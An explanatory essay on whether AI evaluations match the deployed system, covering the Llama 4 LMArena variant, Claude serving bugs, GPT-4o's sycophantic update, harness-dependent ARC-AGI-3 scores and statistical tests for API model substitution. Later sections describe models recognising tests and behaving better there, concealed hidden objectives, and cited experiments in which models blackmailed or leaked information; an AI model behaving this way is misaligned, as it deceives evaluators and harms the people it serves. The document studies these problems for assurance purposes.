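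The claim in that last step is too strong for a customer who only calls the API and so can't recompute the hash. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has pointed the name at a different package by mistake, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the package it lists.

Azarang's survey also includes Replicate, and he found no platform that hashes the full configuration by default. This is compatible with Abraham and Bucknall's finding because they give a host one point for either an immutable deployment identifier or a content hash. Their totals imply that at least five of the seven hosts earned the point, but they name only Replicate as having hashes, so the others must have earned it with an immutable identifier.

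Azarang's finding is about hashes of the whole configuration, which he grades separately from hashes of a model or package. He doesn't report Replicate's grades, but a hash on Replicate would identify only the model's package, not the rest of the support agent's configuration.

A hash also has to identify the version that customers call by default. Azarang notes that Hugging Face gives every state of a model repository a hash, but its endpoints serve the newest state unless the customer pins an older one. An evaluator who recorded the hash in March could be calling different weights in April.

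Replicate's system demonstrates feasibility most convincingly for model files. A large developer would also have to cover its routers, filters and system prompts, which it may change far more often.

### Why developers may not publish proof

Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence and doesn't indicate misconduct. A developer could keep a complete internal record, with the hash of the tested snapshot beside every result, and still score zero for verification. Their study gives no reason to think that any developer secretly served a different model from the one it evaluated.

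Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details. A precise description of a filter can help people evade it, and competitors could learn from a company's routing rules. Some published material is already incomplete. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted risk report. Anthropic's page about Claude Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to the system card for its "complete publicly reported" results, a phrase that allows for unpublished ones.

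Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding identifiers. Printing a snapshot's name beside each score would take little effort, and nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from their hash. The hash of a short system prompt is more revealing, because someone who guessed the text could confirm the guess. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing. Proving that the servers run what the hash identifies is much harder, so a developer could reasonably publish the names before offering that proof.

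Frequent disclosure also has drawbacks. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their proposed triggers for disclosure and new evaluations, which would add compliance work, increase exposure to audits, and limit developers' freedom to change a system quickly. Users benefit from some of that freedom, for instance when a provider has to tighten a filter within hours of an attack. Providers could still do this if they had to log the change and disclose it within a fixed period, as Abraham and Bucknall propose for filters.

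A developer could also let an auditor confidentially check the link between a safety evaluation and the served model, without publishing its filters or prompts. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain, but they looked only at public evidence, so such an auditor might still find one.

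## Three cases in which the evaluation did not describe what users received

Developers seldom publish the internal records that could connect an evaluation to the model they serve. But after three incidents in 2025, the developer or the site that ran the evaluation publicly explained what had gone wrong. These accounts are enough to work out what the records would have contained in each case, and which of the three claims behind a sign-off (identity, authorization or transfer) failed.

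| Incident | System behind the evaluation | System that users received | Who noticed | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | A variant tuned for chat | The standard model | Outside testers, within days | Identity, before release |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | The models as released | For some requests, the same models behind faulty serving software | Users, over several weeks | Identity, after release |
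| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The update | The same update | Users and OpenAI, over a weekend | Transfer |

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025. In its announcement that day, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena and credited it to "an experimental chat version" of the model.

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public ranking site. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. If models $A$ and $B$ have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the expected share of votes for $A$ is

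$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

The experimental version ranked second. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that by 7 April several testers had found that Maverick performed very differently on LMArena than on other platforms, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, explained the difference by pointing to the wording of Meta's own announcement, which showed that LMArena had ranked a different model. LMArena then tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

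The drop of thirty places overstates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that neighboring models' scores often differ only slightly, and that the same ranking placed an older Qwen model above widely used Claude models. The experimental version also fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, so some of its lead came from how its answers were presented.

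Meta told The Verge that the ranked model was a chat-optimized version, one of several it was trying out, according to the paraphrase in heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality users saw to hosts that had not finished setting up the model, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Unfinished setups could explain why Maverick did better on one host than on another, but not the gap between those hosts and LMArena, which was running a different model.

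LMArena partly blamed Meta, saying in a statement on 8 April that the company should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which Maverick's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

The mismatch could be discovered without a hash because the ranked model was labeled `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, and the released model's name did not include "Experimental". A release record with the entry "Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena 1417" would have omitted that word, which was the only sign of a problem. The test was genuine and its score was correct, but the score belonged to another artifact, so Azarang's condition of evidence continuity failed. heise online adds that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized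 versions, and that Meta had labeled the model correctly but hadn't pointed out that the results were not those of the free download.

Only the LMArena score is known to come from the experimental version. But Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. If he is right, readers could not assume that any two of Meta's results described the same model.

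### The best of 27 variants

Meta also tried other private models on LMArena besides Maverick's experimental version. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before the Llama 4 release. They found that LMArena let a few favored companies test many variants and withdraw the scores they didn't like, with no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API. Many of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta. They disclose this and Cohere's own submissions, which include private variants they entered to measure the effect of private testing.

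Picking the best score inflates it even when the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 have the same true strength and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. An error of that size predicts only a 53% share of votes against a model that is actually equal, but it can raise a model several places on a leaderboard where neighboring models are a few points apart. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 also uses a maximum, but there it exaggerates danger rather than quality.

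In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena, as the site is now called, argued that the selection bias disappears quickly and said it would state explicitly that every company may test several variants. New votes do remove the bias if they are votes on the released model. The site's September 2025 policy requires such votes (LMArena, 2025). The leaderboard lists only publicly available models, and scores from votes cast before a model's release are preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

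This rule would have prevented a ranking like Maverick's, but it doesn't establish that the ranked configuration is the one customers use. The policy allows the company to choose a system prompt for its model on the site, and it doesn't mention comparing weights or hashes. For a model behind an API, LMArena still has to trust that the company serves the same model to voters and paying customers.

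### Three faults behind Claude's model names

The evaluated and released versions of Maverick differed from the first day, but a system can also match its evaluation at release and diverge afterward. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that serves the models. The models kept their names throughout, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that their weights changed.

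| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Faulty word selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not given |

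**Wrong servers.** Anthropic was preparing some servers for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, a few ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers caused many more to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

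About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault that affects few requests can reach many people because each person sends many requests. If a share $p$ of requests goes wrong at random, someone who sends $n$ of them has a chance of

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

of being affected at least once. At 0.8%, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests. In reality the errors weren't spread at random. Anthropic's routing tends to send follow-up requests to the server that handled the previous one, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

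The misrouted share also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer who evaluated Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI and then served users through Anthropic's own API would almost certainly have missed the fault in testing.

**Corrupted output.** A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. A faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

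**Faulty word selection.** This fault began with an attempt to fix an older one. Anthropic's models calculate probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that prepares their code for TPUs, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and sometimes that token was dropped. For example, "Paris" might have been unavailable as the next word after "The capital of France is". In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for one form of the problem.

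In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the selection code to deal with the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), that method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic has confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 because user reports were consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

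### Why the tests missed the Claude faults

Anthropic tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. The company gives several reasons why this wasn't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer may not reveal it. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

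In the early weeks, the routing error affected too few requests for most benchmarks to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, accuracy on single questions can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every one of those answers is wrong. By comparison, the unchanged finance agent from the first section varied by twelve points between runs. Even a very precise evaluation will not find a routing error if it runs on a correctly configured server. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

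Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not initially distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine load change. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

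Suppose the company with the support agent had evaluated it on Sonnet 4 on 4 August and promoted it to production two days later. Its records would have correctly shown the same code, instructions and model snapshot on both days. If Anthropic had published a hash of the weights, that would presumably have matched too. Whether the agent was still the evaluated one depends on what "the system" includes. Azarang's list includes the runtime configuration and the environment, so by that standard the evaluated system did not handle any request that reached a faulty server.

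Hashes of the serving software would have helped with only some of these faults. They would have changed when Anthropic installed the faulty configuration and the new selection code, so customers could have seen that something was different, but not that it was worse. Anthropic already knew about those changes. The routing fault is harder to catch with hashes, because each server could have been running the software intended for it. Detecting that fault requires a record of which server answered each request.

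Some users suspected that Anthropic had made its models worse on purpose to save money. The company denies ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and its technical account is detailed enough to make accidental faults the better explanation. Customers still had no way to check this themselves.

A similar problem occurred in 2026, in software even further from the model. InfoQ (2026) describes a later Anthropic postmortem on Claude Code, which covers a caching bug and the removal of earlier context from idle sessions. Anthropic reverted one change on 20 April. The company removed the context deliberately and said it did so to reduce waiting time, though a commenter on Hacker News suspected that the real aim was to cut costs. Users whose sessions had lost earlier context could get worse help even though the model had not changed.

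Anthropic also tested whether an automated code review could have caught the bug. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found it in the original change, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging because such a review could catch faults that are too rare to lower a benchmark score. But Anthropic ran the test on changes it already knew were faulty, so the result doesn't show how well the review would work on the many harmless changes engineers make.

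### A GPT-4o update that passed its checks

In the third incident, users received the same version that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

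Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mainly on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of real users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
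- Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the checks before release did not yet include that work. The company therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against favorable numbers, and it later said that going with the numbers was "the wrong call".

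The A/B test is the most instructive part because it used live traffic, which is the usual remedy when an evaluation has the wrong mix of tasks. The people and their questions were real, but the measure of success was a problem. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a person who has just received flattering advice may well give it a thumbs-up.

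Training for the update had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI's early assessment is that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. If the ratings did push the model toward agreeableness, an A/B test that counted the same kind of ratings was unlikely to reveal it.

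Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the released update differed from the tested one. A complete promotion record would have contained matching hashes, passed evaluations, a favorable A/B test and a decision by people authorized to make it. That record would have correctly shown that the tested model was released with authorization, but the good results in it did not mean that the model would behave well in use. The only warning would have been the testers' comments, if someone had included them in the record.

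It was harder for outsiders to tell which version was running. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under one name. It publishes system cards for big launches, but it didn't announce this update in advance, and it admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. Someone who relied on an evaluation of GPT-4o from the previous year would have had results for a different version. The stopgap created another configuration, the new model with an altered system prompt, which some users had until the rollback reached them.

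OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good. These changes address the gap OpenAI knows about, but the company concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's update in ChatGPT, the product people would use, but public benchmarks often run a model inside other software, called a harness. The harness gives the model each task, returns the results of its actions and controls how much of the earlier work remains available to it. The choice of harness can affect the score more than the choice of model.

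ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals itself. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so it is not just the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

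Those two figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The gaps at equal effort are as follows.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
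| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. At maximum effort, the run also cost less with the Provider Adapter ($17,332) than without it ($26,098).

The explanation is what the model can remember. OpenAI had examined the official harness two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the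 system summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but its argument is sound for anyone who uses ChatGPT or its programming tool Codex, because both products have these two settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use the Standard harness, since a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now publishes both results, clearly labeled.

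Readers can easily overlook those labels. OpenAI cited the 99.9% on its launch page. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. At least part of the apparent improvement between the models came from the change of harness.

For a company that builds an agent, the harness is part of the system configuration. If the support agent's code discards the model's reasoning between steps, a score measured with the reasoning kept describes a different system, even if the model snapshot is the same. Even a score measured with the matching harness doesn't establish how well the agent will handle refund disputes, because they are less predictable than puzzle games. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals,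 and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation results may also fail to transfer because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Some models tend to recognize a test, for example because the scenario is too neat or the names in it are obviously invented. This tendency is called evaluation awareness. It can spoil the result even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training may have made the model more careful in situations that resemble tests.

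A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect could be. Let $m$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it treats a situation as real, and let $a$ be the share of test scenarios that it recognizes. If it always behaves well in those, the test measures a rate of

$$(1-a)\,m.$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $a = 80\%$, the evaluation gives an estimate of 1%. Running ten times as many scenarios would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

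In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu list evaluation awareness among the features of AI agents that make behavioral tests insufficient. They cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from deployment, and in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions.

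Realistic tests should reduce the problem. The requests in a shadow deployment contain no signs of a test, but the tools' replies still may. For example, a copy of the support agent that isn't allowed to issue real refunds might receive suspiciously uniform replies from its refund tool. Isolating the test environment more carefully may make it differ more from production.

### Claims that tests of behavior cannot support

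Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is about what tests can show in principle, not only the practical problem of making them realistic. Tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its error rates for two groups of people are within a stated limit. But lawmakers increasingly also want evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one whenever it is tested produce the same test results, so the results can't show which of the two a company has.

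Zhao's argument about incomplete logs has the same structure, and the remedy is similar. Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from the model's internal calculations rather than from its answers.

They compare the access that 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks implicitly require with the access that outside evaluators usually have, and call the difference the audit gap. In each of the seven cases they examine most closely, the usual access is insufficient for at least one claim. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. The argument about the two models doesn't depend on those ratings.

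As a remedy, they propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for instance, whether a request concerns biological weapons.
- Activation patching alters parts of that activity to find out which components produce a behavior, such as a refusal.
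- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant pattern emerged during that training.

An independent evaluator would try to reproduce each result in a protected computing environment, using thresholds set in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

The strongest figures they cite are for probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes this accurate would still be difficult to use on live traffic. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag 95 deceptive and 999 honest responses in every 100,000, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that a probe can give reproducible results without finding the mechanism that matters. This is why they ask for three kinds of evidence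 and don't want laws to require them yet.

### Limiting damage without proving absence

The kind of statistical evidence that society accepts for aircraft and medical devices could also support some claims about AI, but it doesn't answer Seth and Sankarapu's objection to absence claims. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Seth and Sankarapu accept this reasoning for well-defined claims, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Unlike an aircraft wing, which bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, a model that recognizes trials can behave differently in them, which breaks that assumption.

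A better reply comes from research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it has a hidden objective. The company with the support agent could cap refunds at $100 and send anything larger to a human. That would limit its losses even if it knew nothing about the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite an experiment by Gomez in which related controls, which escalate problems, substantially reduced blackmail.

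Seth and Sankarapu respond that control and internal evidence are used to answer different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. This is a fair point about the laws but less persuasive about safety, because a regulator could ask for evidence that harm is limited instead of proof that a hidden objective is absent. They come close to this position when they write that governance claims should be narrowed if internal evidence can't be made reproducible.

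Control works best for actions that a program can count or block. A control like the refund cap would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, because the harm came from ordinary conversation and no single reply was an obvious violation. A control also limits damage only while it is running, so before relying on the $100 cap, the company would need evidence that the version it tested is active in production and applies to every refund, including those from any servers the company has forgotten.

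## Testing from its outputs which model an API serves

The company with the support agent can check that its refund cap is active by requesting a refund above the cap in production. It can't check the agent's model this directly if another company hosts the model. It can only send prompts and use the answers to test which model is running.

Checking which model an API serves is easiest if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. An outsider can then run a reference copy and compare its answers with the API's. Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model rarely produce the same long answer. Testers therefore compare how often different answers occur. Such a test can flag an API that serves the right model, or it can miss a real difference. The chance of the first error is the false-alarm rate, and the chance of avoiding the second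 is the test's power.

### Two samples and a distance

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the comparison as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts with the same settings to the reference copy and the API, and collects a sample of answers from each. A kernel, $k(y,y')$, measures how similar two answers are. If $P$ is the distribution of the reference's answers and $Q$ that of the API's, the squared distance between them is

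$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two sources are the same, because an answer from one source is then as similar to the other source's answers as to other answers from its own source.

Suppose the prompt asks whether a customer should get a refund, and the model may only reply "yes" or "no". The reference says "yes" 90% of the time and the API 70%. With an exact-match kernel, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the three averages are:

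- two reference answers match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$
- two API answers match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$
- one answer from each matches with probability $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$

The squared distance is $0.82+0.58-2\times0.66=0.08$.

Even two samples from the same model will differ a little, so the tester uses a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. The tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the API runs the reference model, the observed distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. With ten answers from each source, split 9 to 1 for one and 7 to 3 for the other, about 58% of shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, so the tester has learned almost nothing. With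 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, only about one shuffle in 1,000 gives a distance that large.

Exact matching doesn't work for long answers because almost no two are identical. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts, ten samples per prompt and answers of up to 50 tokens, the test's median power to detect an altered model was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models were either quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision, or watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern. The test had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

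### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine providers, who claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models from Meta. The test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

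Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that its coauthor Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. Gao and colleagues didn't share the work with any provider before publishing it.

Some of the differences were large. On one task, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers varied less than the reference's, which a host could cause by changing how it samples words.

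### Differences with innocent causes

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear false alarm. The MMD test flagged a Mistral model served through Hugging Face in every trial because the interface left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character one place to the left, so the test's kernel, which compares characters position by position, registered mismatches almost everywhere. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials, compared with 14% for the same model on a different chip in their own laboratory.

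Other innocent mistakes can affect customers. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. Its post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make vLLM reproduce the tool calls of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The post recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates, which are the rules for turning a conversation into the text that the model reads. A host with an older template could serve the right weights and still get worse tool calls.

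Moonshot now publishes a conformity check for hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users reported strange benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking, and that many of these cases came from wrong decoding parameters, such as temperature. Moonshot then tested various hosts against its own API and found widespread differences. It released the check, a six-part tool called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with Kimi K2.6.

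| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in image handling, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers, including damage from quantization |
| Tool-call test | Calls at the wrong moment or in the wrong format |
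| SWE-Bench | Faults in complete programming tasks |

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool-call test replays Moonshot's prompts to the host. It then compares the reason each response ended and the content of any tool call with a stored baseline from Moonshot's own API. This test would be more useful for the support agent than a distance between texts, because the company mostly needs to know whether the model calls the refund tool when it should.

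The verifier suits hosts that want to serve the model correctly. It uses fixed prompts, most of them public, so a dishonest host could recognize them and send only those to the genuine model. Because Moonshot's API supplies the baseline, a customer can't use the verifier to check whether Moonshot serves the weights it published.

### One answer per prompt

The MMD test also gives a dishonest host a clue, because the tester sends each prompt many times. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to look like ordinary traffic. It works as follows:

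1. The tester takes 100 real user questions and sends each one to the API once and to the reference copy 100 times.
2. The reference model scores every answer. For each token, the tester looks up its place in the model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. An answer made of the model's first choices gets a low score.
3. The tester finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.
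4. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the reference model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers it is ranked against, so it is equally likely to take any rank. Answers from a substitute model tend to cluster at some ranks.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged about 0.05, no better than its false-alarm rate. It averaged at least 0.86 when the weights were the same but the host had added a hidden system prompt meant to remove the model's safeguards. The test can therefore reveal changed instructions as well as changed weights.

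On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 95% of trials. It flagged the Mistral endpoint with the missing space in only 19%.

### Swapping only some of the requests

A host can answer some requests with the advertised model and others with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of this mixing in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*.

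In the refund example, suppose the host sends only 20% of requests to the substitute, which answers "yes" 70% of the time. The API then answers "yes" 86% of the time overall, and the squared distance from the reference falls from 0.08 to $0.04^2+0.04^2=0.0032$, a twenty-fifth of what it was when the substitute handled every request.

Cai and colleagues found the same loss of statistical power in practice. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an API that served only the original model. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

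Cai and colleagues' second objection is that honest servers also differ from one another. They point to large MMD distances between instances of the same model, even at a host they consider reputable. They also sent 100 questions to several API services and to local copies of two models, all set to choose the most probable next token. The answers should in theory have been identical, but they never matched exactly. The researchers attribute this to small variations in GPU arithmetic and differences between the hosts' algorithms.

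A tester can't resolve both of these objections by adjusting the threshold, because raising it to allow for variation among honest hosts means missing more partial substitutions, and lowering it to catch those means falsely accusing honest hosts more often.

Simpler checks work no better. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style were right about half the time in telling a quantized model from the original, which is no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself reveals at most its family and developer, and a host can change the answer with a system prompt. Benchmark scores can also differ very little between versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

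Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens, carry more information than the text. But they too vary with hardware and software, and in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, didn't return them.

### How API-TAIL separates settings from substitutes

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one test meant to answer both objections. The company TokenRhythm Technologies wrote the paper, so the results below are the developer's assessment of its own method.

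The test relies on honest changes in settings affecting the answers differently from partial substitution. If a host raises the temperature or adds a repetition penalty, all its answers become somewhat more or less likely under the reference model, but if it sends one request in ten to another model, most answers stay normal and a few stand out.

**Scoring surprise.** The tester runs the reference model over each answer from the API. The surprisal of a token is $s_t=-\log q_t$, where $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to it. The tester subtracts the surprisal that the model expects on average at that position, $H_t$, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation:

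$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature at which the tester evaluates the model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. For the one-word refund answer with probabilities of 90% and 10%, "yes" scores −0.33 and "no" scores 3. In a longer answer from the right model, the scores of expected and unexpected words largely cancel out, so the answer's score stays near zero. A different model is more likely to keep producing words that are improbable under the reference model.

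The tester doesn't know which temperature the host uses, so API-TAIL tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the whole batch's scores closest to zero. This compensates for changes that affect every answer, including some unrelated to temperature.

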